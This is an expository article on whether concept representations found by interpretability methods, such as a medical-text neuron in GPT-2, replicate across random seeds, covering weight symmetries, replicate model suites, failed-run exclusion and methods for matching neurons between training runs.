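# Testing whether a learned concept representation replicates across random seeds

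## What does it mean for a concept to replicate across seeds?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network, and many of its results tie a human concept to one small part of one network. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) describes a neuron in a GPT-2 language model that fires on medical text, such as abstracts from the PubMed database, and not on other text. If someone trains the same architecture again on the same data and with the same settings, but from a different random starting point, the new network will probably predict text about as well as the old one. It may not have a medical neuron, though, and it isn't obvious what would count as having one. A neuron somewhere else that does the same job might count, and so might a trace of the concept spread over a whole layer.

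### What a seed sets

Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in shuffled order. The random seed is the number that fixes the starting weights, the data order, and the smaller random choices that some training procedures make. A replicate (some papers say "refit") is a model trained again with the same architecture, data and settings but a different seed. The anchor run is the replicate in which a researcher first located the concept, and the other replicates are compared with it.

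Models that differ only in their random seed tend to score alike. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights, and their accuracies on the ImageNet validation set ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. They then asked whether the networks had learned largely the same features or radically different ones that happened to perform similarly. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) similarly asked whether two teams using the same architecture and data would end up with the same attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between positions in a text. They worry that someone who trains a model on data about a disease and finds an interpretable mechanism inside it may take that mechanism for a fact about the disease, when it could be an accident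 of one training run.

### Units, directions and ways of finding a concept

A layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, the activations. A unit, or neuron, is one position in that list. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. Its outgoing weights determine how it affects later computation. The medium-sized GPT-2 that Gurnee and colleagues studied has 24 layers of 4,096 units each, or 98,304 in all.

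A direction is a weighted combination of units. A single unit is the simplest direction, with every other unit weighted zero. Researchers need the broader notion because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) show a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In the same network, a clean car detector in one layer feeds into a number of units in the next layer that seem to mainly detect dogs, so a combination of units represents cars in that layer. In a second training run, the medical concept could likewise be present without having its own unit.

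One way to trace a concept to a part of a network is probing. A researcher collects a layer's activations on, say, a thousand medical passages and a thousand others, then trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier also works on new passages, the layer contains information about whether a passage is medical, though the network may not use it. If the classifier is linear, its weights also give a direction for the concept in the layer's activation space.

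Ablation means removing part of a model and observing what changes. Gurnee and colleagues ablated one layer-4 neuron's contribution to the input of an attention head in layer 5. The head then paid less attention to the marker at the start of the text and its output grew, so the neuron had been suppressing the head's output.

Steering instead sets or amplifies part of the model. In the same study, setting a certain last-layer neuron to higher values made the model's next-word prediction more uncertain but mostly preserved the ranking of the candidate words.

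A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few features, which are directions from a large learned dictionary. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* reports that an SAE extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model.

Whichever tool a researcher picks, the fixed series of steps that leads from concept to part is the localisation procedure. (Some of these tools, SAEs among them, have random seeds of their own.)

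### Why unit 17 need not be unit 17

The natural first check would be to open the second network and look at the unit with the same number. This fails for a reason that has nothing to do with what the network has learned. Take a tiny network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, where ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

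h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = 3h₁ − 2h₂

For the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 the hidden units take the values 3 and 2, and the output is 3·3 − 2·2 = 5. Now swap the two units together with all their weights, incoming and outgoing. The first unit now computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2 and has outgoing weight −2. The second computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) = 3 and has outgoing weight 3. The output is −2·2 + 3·3 = 5, as before. (Had the outgoing weights stayed behind, the output would have been 3·2 − 2·3 = 0.)

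Nothing depends on the input chosen. With N hidden units, *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes the layer's output as

Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and constant of unit j, aⱼ its outgoing weights and σ the nonlinear function. A sum does not care about the order of its terms, so any reordering of the units gives the same function. The number of such reorderings is absurd. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a plain three-layer network with 512 units per layer, and they point out that only the random seed decides which of these equivalent versions a training run arrives at. If the medical neuron has exactly one counterpart among the 4,096 units of the same layer in the second run, the chance that the counterpart carries the same number is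 1 in 4,096.

The scale of a unit's activations can differ between runs, as well as its position. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. An activation of 6 in one run may therefore mean the same as an activation of 3 in another. GELU, the smoother function that GPT-2 uses, lacks this property.

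### When a rotation changes nothing

The residual stream of a transformer, the architecture of GPT-2 and most later language models, has far more freedom than this. It is a running vector to which each layer adds its output, and the next layers take it as their input. Suppose a layer multiplies this vector x by a weight matrix W to compute Wx. If we rotate x to Qx, where Q is an orthogonal matrix (QᵀQ = I), which preserves all lengths and angles, and change W to WQᵀ, the layer computes WQᵀQx = Wx, as before, although every coordinate of the residual stream has changed.

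*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that this works for a whole transformer under certain conditions. The rotation must be applied to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. Since all layers add into the same vector, *ARO* (2026) notes, the embedding, every layer and the output head must share one rotation. The normalisation between layers must also give the same result whether the rotation comes before or after it. RMSNorm meets this condition because it rescales a vector according to its length, which rotation doesn't change. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, does not, because it also subtracts the average of the coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this treats the direction in which all coordinates are equal differently from the others. Folding the subtraction into the neighbouring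 weight matrices solves the problem by turning a LayerNorm model into an equivalent RMSNorm model, which can be rotated freely.

The remaining condition is that no function acts on the rotated coordinates one at a time. Hidden units inside a layer don't meet this condition because the activation function acts on each one separately, so they can be reordered but not rotated arbitrarily. For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

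*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) sorts the parts of a transformer by the kinds of changes that can be made to each without changing the model's output. This directly affects how to compare two runs.

| Part | Change that leaves the output the same | What it means for comparing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units of a feed-forward layer with GELU | Reordering | A unit is a real object, its number is not |
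| Attention heads in one layer | Reordering, and splitting a head into weighted copies | Same as for units, with the added chance of one head matching several |
| Vectors inside a single head | Any invertible linear map, if the partner matrix undoes it | Only the products of the paired matrices are comparable |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Rotation | Single coordinates need not mean anything |

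In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) multiplied every matrix of a trained transformer by a random rotation or its inverse. The test loss barely changed from about 3.02, and it differed much more between random seeds.

But in their 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, with extreme values, which shouldn't happen if the coordinates are arbitrary. After ruling out other causes, they suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it rescales each weight's update separately. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, supports this suspicion, since the extreme values did not appear when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam. So the model can compute the same function under any rotation of the coordinates, but ordinary training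 favours some rotations. This makes single coordinates of the residual stream a little less arbitrary than the algebra suggests, though their numbering is still arbitrary.

Some evidence suggests that changing the seed may only relabel a network's parts, so that every replicate is otherwise the same network. Ainsworth and colleagues reordered the units of one image classifier to match another, then blended the two networks' weights in varying proportions. For one type of network on a small image dataset, the blends performed as well as the originals, which would be very surprising if the two had little in common. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the blends still performed worse than the originals. Theus and colleagues blended GPT-2 models with little or no loss of performance once they allowed rotations of the residual stream. However, these results measure the performance of whole networks,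 and a replicate could lack one neuron among 98,304 with little effect on performance.

### The universality hypothesis and four levels of agreement

The broad version of this question is the universality hypothesis, which Olah and colleagues proposed as a "speculative" claim. It says that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, where a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Their evidence, which they called "anecdotal", was that detectors for curves, and for boundaries between finely and coarsely patterned areas, appeared in image networks as different as AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. They also warned that two units can be highly correlated and still detect different things, such as fur texture and dog bodies. If the hypothesis holds in a strong form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features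 and consult it when studying a new model. If it mostly fails, they have to start over with each model.

Changing the seed is a narrow test of this hypothesis, but a feature that disappears when only the seed changes is a poor candidate for a law about neural networks. Gurnee and colleagues assume that a new seed is the smallest change one can make to a model, smaller than a new dataset or size, and treat the agreement they find across seeds as a rough bound on what to expect from larger changes. They found close counterparts in other runs for only 1–5% of neurons.

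They also separate four levels at which models can agree. Functional agreement means that two networks give the same outputs for the same inputs. Algorithmic agreement means that they reach those outputs by the same steps. Two networks that sort lists perfectly, for example, may use different sorting methods. Representational agreement means that both networks contain the same information, such as the position of a word in the text. Implementational agreement means that individual components specialise in the same way, as when each network has a neuron for French text. Agreement at each level comes in degrees, and agreement at one level is weak evidence of agreement at another. Li and colleagues' four networks were nearly equal in accuracy, but this did not show whether their units matched.

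### A ladder of claims about one concept

These levels describe whole models or parts of them. For a single concept that someone has located in an anchor run, they turn into four claims, roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. A probe can decode the concept in every run.
2. The concept sits at a similar depth in every run.
3. In every run, one part matches the part from the anchor run and carries the concept.
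4. Intervening on that part has the same effect in every run.

The first claim is about represented information, and for many concepts it is easy to meet. Medical passages are full of words like "patient" and "dose", so a probe might well succeed on almost any layer of almost any language model, including one that never uses the information. A failed probe would therefore be more informative than a successful one.

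A slightly stronger claim is that the concept forms at a similar depth in each run. One run might form it in layer 6 of 24 and another only in layer 18, and both would pass a test of whether the concept is present. A researcher who has found a concept in the middle layers of one model and wants to advise others to look there needs the claim about depth.

The third claim belongs to the implementation level. Because of the symmetries, unit numbers don't correspond across runs, so testing the claim requires a similarity measure to match the parts. The answer can also depend on the kind of part being compared. If the second run spreads the medical concept over forty units, the claim is false for individual units but may still be true for directions. The warning about fur and dogs also applies, since a unit that correlates well with the medical neuron might respond to scientific prose in general.

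Even if two neurons match well, deleting them may have different effects. Deleting the medical neuron in the anchor run might make the model noticeably worse at predicting drug names, while deleting its counterpart in a replicate does almost nothing because other units there serve the same function. This is plausible because Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicate neurons within a single model and noted that such redundancy complicates ablation studies. Conversely, pushing along a direction may have the same effect in two runs whose single units do not match at all, so a concept can pass a higher test on the ladder while failing a lower one. Even a concept that passes all four tests could be computed differently in different runs, with the medical signal assembled from different units in earlier layers, so a claim about the algorithm would also require comparing those earlier steps.

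## How are replicate models obtained?

Testing whether a concept recurs requires at least one network besides the anchor run, and usually several. Researchers can train these replicates themselves or download a set that someone else has trained.

### What to hold fixed

Besides the architecture and the data, replicates should share the same code, number of training steps and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the batch size, which is the amount of text a model processes per step). Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, could not keep all of these the same when they trained 25 new copies of BERT, a widely used language model from Google. The original training text was not available, so they used a newer collection made by the same method. They also changed a few settings, and still could not reproduce the original exactly. On most tasks the original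 BERT scored within the range of the new models, but it scored higher than all 25 on one task and lower than them on a reading-comprehension test. The 25 models are therefore good replicates of each other but not of the original BERT. Someone who found a concept in the original should locate it again in one of the 25 and use that model as the anchor run.

Public models can also look like replicates when they aren't. For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained language models of eight sizes on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and then trained all eight again on a version without near-duplicates. A difference between the two models of the same size could therefore come from the data. An earlier version of the suite is still online, and some of its models used batches twice as large.

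Models trained on "the same data" with different seeds may not see exactly the same text. The Pile has 334 billion tokens (the word pieces that a model reads), but the Pythia models train on only about 300 billion, so a new shuffle might leave out different text. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained five small Pythia models from new seeds. They note that their code shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so each seed changes the sequences themselves as well as their order. This probably matters little for a common concept, but it might matter for one that appears in only a few hundred documents.

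### Initial weights and data order

To tell the effects of the initial weights and the data order apart, a researcher can give each its own seed and train every combination:

| | Data order 1 | Data order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Initial weights A** | A1 (anchor run) | A2 |
| **Initial weights B** | B1 | B2 |

Comparing A1 with B1 isolates the effect of the initial weights, and comparing A1 with A2 isolates that of the data order. B2 differs from A1, the anchor run, in both, like an ordinary replicate.

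Suppose that deleting the medical neuron raises the loss (the model's prediction error) on medical text by 0.30 in A1, and that deleting its counterpart raises it by 0.10 in B1, 0.28 in A2 and 0.09 in B2. Then changing the initial weights lowers the effect by about 0.2 under either data order, while changing the data order barely alters it. If the value in B2 were 0.30 instead, the effect of the initial weights would depend on the data order. This interaction, measured by (B2 − A2) − (B1 − A1), is 0.01 in the first case and 0.22 in the second.

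One such square covers only two sets of initial weights, so a general claim needs several squares. Training A1 twice with both seeds unchanged also helps, because parallel hardware can round sums differently from run to run, and these small differences can grow during training.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports how much the final loss of a 300-million-parameter (300M) model varied across seeds, with five runs per condition. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. If the two sources were independent and their effects added, varying both should give √(0.0076² + 0.0072²) ≈ 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but either source alone appears to produce nearly the full spread. This fits earlier work, cited in the paper, showing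 that a small instability is enough to cause most of the variation in a model's final loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) similarly found that the benchmark accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter (1.3B) models still varied substantially when the data order was fixed.

So a researcher who only wants to know whether a concept recurs can change both seeds at once and save the extra runs. The crossed design becomes useful when the concept doesn't recur and the researcher wants to know why. (None of these results concern the location of a concept, which might depend on the two seeds differently than the loss does.)

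PolyPythias includes some of the runs needed to cross data seeds with weight seeds. At the 160M size, three extra runs change only the data seed and three change only the weight seed, while the ordinary runs with seeds 1, 2 and 3 change both. If the seed numbers mean the same thing in all these runs, as the model names suggest, they form three complete 2×2 designs, each of which includes the default run.

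It also helps to check that the seed controls all the randomness it is meant to. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed set the initial weights but was never passed to the data shuffler, so all three runs in each group saw the same batches in the same order. Printing the first batch of each run would reveal this mistake.

### Checking that replicates perform equally well

If a replicate lacks the medical neuron and also predicts text badly, it may have learned less overall. A missing neuron is more interesting in a replicate that performs as well as the anchor run, so researchers have to compare performance first.

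How large a difference counts as unusual depends on the test. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7B models that differed only in their initial weights. On HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions about how a passage continues, the models averaged 70.1% with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. On HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems, they averaged 11.9% with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. A two-point gap between replicates would therefore be very unusual on HellaSwag but ordinary on HumanEval. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their similar scores don't show that they are equally good.

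Loss on text that was not used to train any of the models is more sensitive than accuracy because it reflects small changes in probability. Madaan and colleagues found a similar effect on HellaSwag test questions, where the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation was about three times as high when they scored answer probabilities instead of whether answers were right.

Average loss can hide a weakness in the area the concept belongs to. For the medical neuron, the replicates should have similar loss on both medical text and text in general.

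### Failed runs

Some replicates will not pass. To find them, Van der Wal and colleagues compared the runs' final accuracies on four tests. For each test and model size, they flagged any run more than two standard deviations from the mean of the ten seeds. They flagged two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at the 410M size, which were also the only runs with sudden spikes in training loss.

The rule worked here, but it is unreliable with so few runs. If two of ten runs fail equally badly and the other eight have identical losses, the two failures inflate the standard deviation so much that neither lies more than two standard deviations from the mean. A limit on the distance from the median loss avoids this problem.

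Whatever the rule is, the researcher should write it down before looking for the concept in any replicate. Suppose that seven of ten replicates contain a medical neuron, and that two of the three without it have slightly higher loss than the rest. A researcher who knew this could justify dropping those two, which would raise the rate from 70% to 88%. The justification might even sound sensible, because among ten training runs, those without the neuron will almost always have something odd about them. The researcher can prevent this by fixing the rule beforehand and basing it only on loss and training logs.

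*torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) illustrates how much selecting seeds can change a result. Picard trained an image classifier from 10,000 seeds. The standard deviation of its accuracy was only 0.23 points, but accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. He suspects that researchers often search for lucky seeds without meaning to, by adjusting a model until the result looks good.

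Excluded runs still belong in the write-up. Leaving them out of the result is reasonable if the claim is about successfully trained models, but if it is about what happens when someone trains this architecture with these settings, two unstable runs out of ten should count. Reporting the result both with and without the excluded runs lets readers choose which to use.

### Pretraining again or only fine-tuning again

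Pretraining is the long first phase in which a language model learns from a large body of text. Fine-tuning then adapts it to a task with much less data. Fine-tuning one pretrained model from ten seeds takes little compute and produces ten different models. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that fine-tuned BERT models can vary substantially with the seed, through both initial weights and data order.

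But all ten models are fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. If that network contains a medical neuron, they probably contain it too, even in the same position, so their agreement is little evidence that pretraining would produce it again. In Picard's fine-tuning experiments, ImageNet accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point across 50 seeds, and he similarly warns that this underestimates the true variability because every run began from the same pretrained model.

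Some replicates are only partly independent. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a 1.6B model that was 90% through its pretraining and finished the training three times on different text. The standard deviation of the average test score was only 0.1 points, but the three models had most of their training in common. A neuron that formed before the split would count as replicated three times although it had formed only once.

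Sellam and colleagues express the distinction as one between an artifact, meaning a particular trained model, and the procedure that produced it. Fine-tuning runs can show that a concept in one artifact survives further training. A claim about the procedure needs new pretraining runs. When a study has both, the pretraining runs are the ones to count. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each of their 25 models five times per task, which gives 125 fine-tuned models but still only 25 independent replicates. (Their statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, treats the two kinds of seed separately.)

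### Public suites

Most researchers can't pretrain language models many times, so they rely on three public suites:

| Suite | Models | Pretraining runs | What differs between runs | Saved checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | BERT-Base | 25 | Initial weights and data order together | Final model for all 25, plus 28 earlier ones for five runs |
| Stanford Mistral | GPT-2 small (124M) and medium (355M) | 5 small, 5 medium | Random seed | 600 per run |
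| PolyPythias | Pythia at 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M | 10 per size, 50 in all, of which 45 are new | Initial weights and batch composition together, plus the six 160M runs that change only one | 154 per run |

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. With enough checkpoints, a researcher can see when a concept forms in each run, as well as whether it is there at the end.

MultiBERTs offers the most runs of a single model, which helps in estimating how often something occurs. However, BERT fills in missing words using the text on both sides, while GPT-2 and Pythia predict the next word from the text before it, so a result from MultiBERTs may not hold for them. PolyPythias is the only one of the three that covers more than two model sizes.

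### What PolyPythias shows about stability

Van der Wal and colleagues first compared performance on eight language tests. Among models of the same size, accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from the two outliers. But on four of the tests, every model scored close to chance, so only the other four are very informative.

Similar accuracy did not mean similar answers. To compare the answers, they used Cohen's kappa,

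κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of questions on which two models agree and c is the share expected by chance. Agreement with seed 0 peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If a test has four options and the models use them equally often, then c is 0.25, and a kappa of 0.5 means that two replicates agree on 62.5% of the questions. They would give different answers to more than a third of them. The early peak is probably not a sign of shared knowledge, since van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all models begin by choosing the same wrong answers.

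Measures of gender bias varied much more between seeds. The paper attributes this to unreliable tests, not real differences in bias. In any study of replicates, some of the spread between runs can come from the measurement.

They next used probes to test for seven kinds of linguistic information, including parts of speech, names, sentiment and topic. The amount of information the probes could extract, and how efficiently they extracted it, changed over training in much the same way in every seed. Most of the information appeared between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The changes were also similar across model sizes, with average correlations of 0.99 for the probes' accuracy score and 0.98 for efficiency.

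They conclude that representations remain similar across seeds, but it is easy to read too much into this. Each probe used a weighted mixture of all layers, so the results support the claim that the information is present in every run but don't show its depth. They also measured the angle between probes from successive checkpoints of the same run, which shows how quickly a representation changes during training but not whether two seeds use the same or even similar directions.

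In the third analysis, van der Wal and colleagues computed statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as their average size, and used a statistical model (a hidden Markov model) to sort the checkpoints into five states. Nearly all runs passed through the states in the same order and at similar times. At 160M, for example, the second transition came at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 800 steps. The 410M runs were less regular, even without the outliers.

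Seeds 3 and 4 at 410M entered one state too early, skipped the next and later fell back to an earlier one. They departed from the usual sequence of states long before their test scores dropped. However, reliable predictions of final performance needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, which is too late to be much use for stopping bad runs early. States predicted performance at 410M almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), but there were only ten runs and two scored far below the rest. A model that only separated those two from the others would also fit well.

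*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) studied the same suite in more detail by comparing the probabilities that replicates assign to every possible next token. It used five seeds per size, including the outlier seed 3. The replicates grew more alike until about step 256, while they were learning how common each word is, then diverged until about step 2,000 as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

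Replicates agreed well in their predictions of frequent words and function words such as "the", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, their predictions differed more at the end of training than at the start. This is a concern for the medical neuron, because many medical terms are rare nouns. If replicates disagree in their predictions of these terms, their internal parts may well differ too.

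### What replication costs and how far it reaches

Biderman and colleagues considered training the original Pythia suite with multiple seeds but trained one copy of each model instead. They estimated in 2023 that 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars, which they called "ruinously expensive".

The large models account for most of that compute. One run is reported to take 1,030 GPU-hours at 160M, 2,540 at 410M, 33,500 at 6.9B and 72,300 at 12B. Ten replicates at 410M would need 25,400 GPU-hours, less than a single run at 6.9B. For comparison, each MultiBERTs run took about 1,728 hours on TPUs, Google's own chips.

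This explains why the public suites stop at 410M, but replicates of larger models exist. *Physics of Language Models* trained 1.3B models from eight seeds. Smith, Reddy and Schwab presented *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity* at a 2026 meeting of the American Physical Society. It used a 1.7B model with variants that differ in initial weights, data order or the subset of data used, though variants trained on different subsets aren't strictly replicates. The variants' output distributions differed but became more similar during training. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) goes up to 3B, with three seeds for each training method, though its main experiments are single runs because of the cost.

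The ten 7B models from Madaan and colleagues (2024) are larger than any of these, but van der Wal and colleagues (2025) noted that they were not public. Their training also stopped early, after 210 billion tokens. When Madaan and colleagues trained a similar 13B model for longer, its MMLU score jumped only at around 800 billion tokens, so the ten replicates could not contain whatever forms inside a model at that point.

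The studies of these larger sets compared test scores or output probabilities, so they don't show whether the same concept is represented in a matching part of each model. No public replicates exist for frontier models, which are larger still and go through much more training. The results of Fehlauer and colleagues give some reason to expect more agreement at larger sizes, but their largest model had 410 million parameters, and they compared the models' predictions, not how the models compute them.

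## How is a unit matched with its counterpart in another run?

Suppose a researcher has found the medical neuron in one of the five medium-sized GPT-2 models from the Stanford suite and wants to know whether the other four have one too. The researcher can run all five models on the same text and look in each of the other four for a unit that is active on the same words as the medical neuron. The neuron's number and weights are not much of a guide, since both can differ between equivalent networks.

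The procedure has five steps:

1. Run both models on the same inputs.
2. Record every unit's activation on every input (in a language model, on every token).
3. Compute the correlation of each unit in one model with each unit in the other.
4. Choose partners from the resulting table.
5. Test the chosen pairs on fresh inputs.

Li and colleagues used the first four steps on their image classifiers in 2015, and Gurnee and colleagues later applied them to GPT-2. The fifth step guards against selection bias, where pairs look well matched only because the researcher picked the best-looking ones.

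Both studies used the Pearson correlation,

ρ = E[(u − μᵤ)(v − μᵥ)] / (σᵤσᵥ),

where u and v are the activations of the two units on the same input, μ and σ are each unit's mean and standard deviation, and E is the average over inputs. The result lies between −1 and 1. It doesn't depend on the scale of either unit, so activations of 0, 0, 6 and 2 on four tokens in one run and of 0, 0, 3 and 1 in the other have a correlation of exactly 1.

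Correlation can miss nonlinear relationships. To check whether this matters, Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the other's, whatever the form of the relationship. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

Comparing every unit in one run of GPT-2 medium with every unit in another takes 98,304², or about 9.7 billion, correlations. Gurnee and colleagues computed them over 100 million tokens. This doesn't require storing all the activations, because running sums of u, v, u², v² and uv are enough, where u and v are the activations of the two units. Li and colleagues compared only units in the same layer, which would reduce the number for GPT-2 medium to about 400 million but would miss a medical neuron that is in layer 6 of one run and layer 8 of another.

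### Choosing partners

Take a layer with three units in each run and these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| **A2** | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| **A3** | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Best-partner matching, which Li and colleagues call semi-matching, takes the highest value in each row. It matches A1 and A2 to B1, and A3 to B3. It leaves B2 unmatched, although B2 correlates at 0.80 with A1. The result also depends on which run you start from. Starting from run B matches both B1 and B2 to A1.

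One-to-one matching allows each unit only one partner and uses the pairing with the highest total. In this example, that pairing is A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.40 = 2.05. The diagonal pairing (A1 with B1, A2 with B2, A3 with B3) totals only 1.60. Three units have just six possible pairings, but 4,096 units have too many to try them all.

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without doing so. It starts by turning each correlation into a cost, such as 1 − ρ. Every complete pairing uses exactly one entry from each row and one from each column, so subtracting a constant from a whole row or column lowers the cost of every pairing equally and doesn't change which one is cheapest. The algorithm subtracts the smallest cost in each row (0.10, 0.15 and 0.60), then the smallest remaining cost in each column (0, 0.10 and 0):

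| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| **A2** | 0 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| **A3** | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

No cost is negative, so a pairing that uses only zeros must be the cheapest. A2 has its only zero at B1, which leaves B2 for A1 and B3 for A3. In larger tables the zeros often don't allow a complete pairing at first, and the algorithm keeps shifting costs between rows and columns until they do. (Li and colleagues name a different algorithm, Hopcroft–Karp, for the same task.)

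If A1 is the medical neuron, the two methods disagree about its counterpart. One-to-one matching gives A1 its second choice because, compared with the diagonal pairing, this lowers A1's match score by only 0.10 and raises A2's by 0.55. That makes sense for aligning a whole layer, but someone studying a single concept has no reason to accept a worse partner for the sake of another unit. Best-partner matching is the better first step in that case, and a disagreement with one-to-one matching is a sign that several units may share the role.

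One-to-one matching also must pair every unit, even one with no counterpart. Li and colleagues give the example of one network with six units for human faces and another with five. Five of the six can have good partners, but the sixth ends up with an almost unrelated unit. Li and colleagues found that where the two methods disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse.

A stricter rule accepts a pair only if each unit is the other's best partner. In the example, this keeps A1 with B1 and A3 with B3, and leaves A2 without a partner. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* to compare language models from different families, a larger change than a new seed. In one test, a Pythia neuron with a mutual partner in another family picked out JavaScript functions from mixed code with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means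 no errors. Another JavaScript neuron, without such a partner, scored 0.09. This is a single case, but it suggests that mutual matching can find units with a clear role. A mutual match can still be weak, though, since the rule accepts A3 and B3 at a correlation of only 0.40.

### Matching groups of units

Units A1 and A2 in one run both correlate strongly with unit B1 in another, and A1 also correlates strongly with B2. Perhaps both runs use two units to represent the same information but divide it differently between those units. A researcher can find such cases by matching groups of units in one run with groups in the other, which is called many-to-many matching.

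Li and colleagues first tried to predict each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. An average of 4.7 units predicted one unit fairly well in the first layer, and an average of 2.5 did so in the second. Predictions were poor in deeper layers even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues did not fully understand why. They also clustered the units of both networks together by correlation. One cluster contained four units from one network and three from the other, all of which responded to green objects.

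Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, replaced these techniques with a formal definition. They write a unit's activations on all the inputs as one long vector, z. A group X in one run matches a group Y in the other if a weighted sum of Y's vectors comes close to each vector in X, and the reverse also holds. "Close" means that the remaining error is at most a fraction ε of the vector's length:

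dist(zₓ, span(Y)) ≤ ε‖zₓ‖ for every unit x in X,

and likewise for every unit y in Y. Here span(Y) is the set of all weighted sums of Y's vectors. The definition suits neural networks because the next layer receives weighted sums of units. If the error is zero, then whatever a later unit can read from X, it could also read from Y.

To find the largest match in a layer, their algorithm starts with all the units of both runs. It removes each unit that the other run's remaining units can't reproduce closely enough, and repeats this until nothing changes. They also look for simple matches, which don't break down into smaller ones. Many simple matches with one unit from each run would mean that many individual units correspond across the runs, but if every simple match contains hundreds of units, only large groups correspond.

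Group matching can find a medical signal that is in a single unit in one run but spread over forty in another. But a large group may reproduce the medical neuron's activations without containing anything specifically medical, because a weighted sum of several hundred units can fit many activation patterns. If there are as many units as inputs, such as 4,096 of each, and the units' activations are linearly independent, a weighted sum can reproduce any pattern perfectly. A group match is therefore weak evidence of replication unless the inputs far outnumber the units.

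Residual-stream directions can be even harder to match. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that SAE features in Pythia-70M had average correlations below 0.08 across seeds, which rose to between 0.25 and 0.44 after a rotation aligned the runs.

### Soft matching

One-to-one matching requires layers of equal size. Replicates have equal layer sizes by definition, but the sizes can differ if a researcher drops units that never activate or includes a model of another width. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) extends the method to such cases by allowing a unit's match to be divided among several units.

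Suppose run X has Nₓ units and run Y has N_y. Each unit in X has a supply of 1/Nₓ to distribute among the units in Y, each of which must receive 1/N_y in total. If Pᵢⱼ is the amount that goes from unit i to unit j, the soft matching distance is

d = √( min Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² ),

where xᵢ and yⱼ are the units' activations over all inputs and the minimum is over all permitted ways of distributing the supply.

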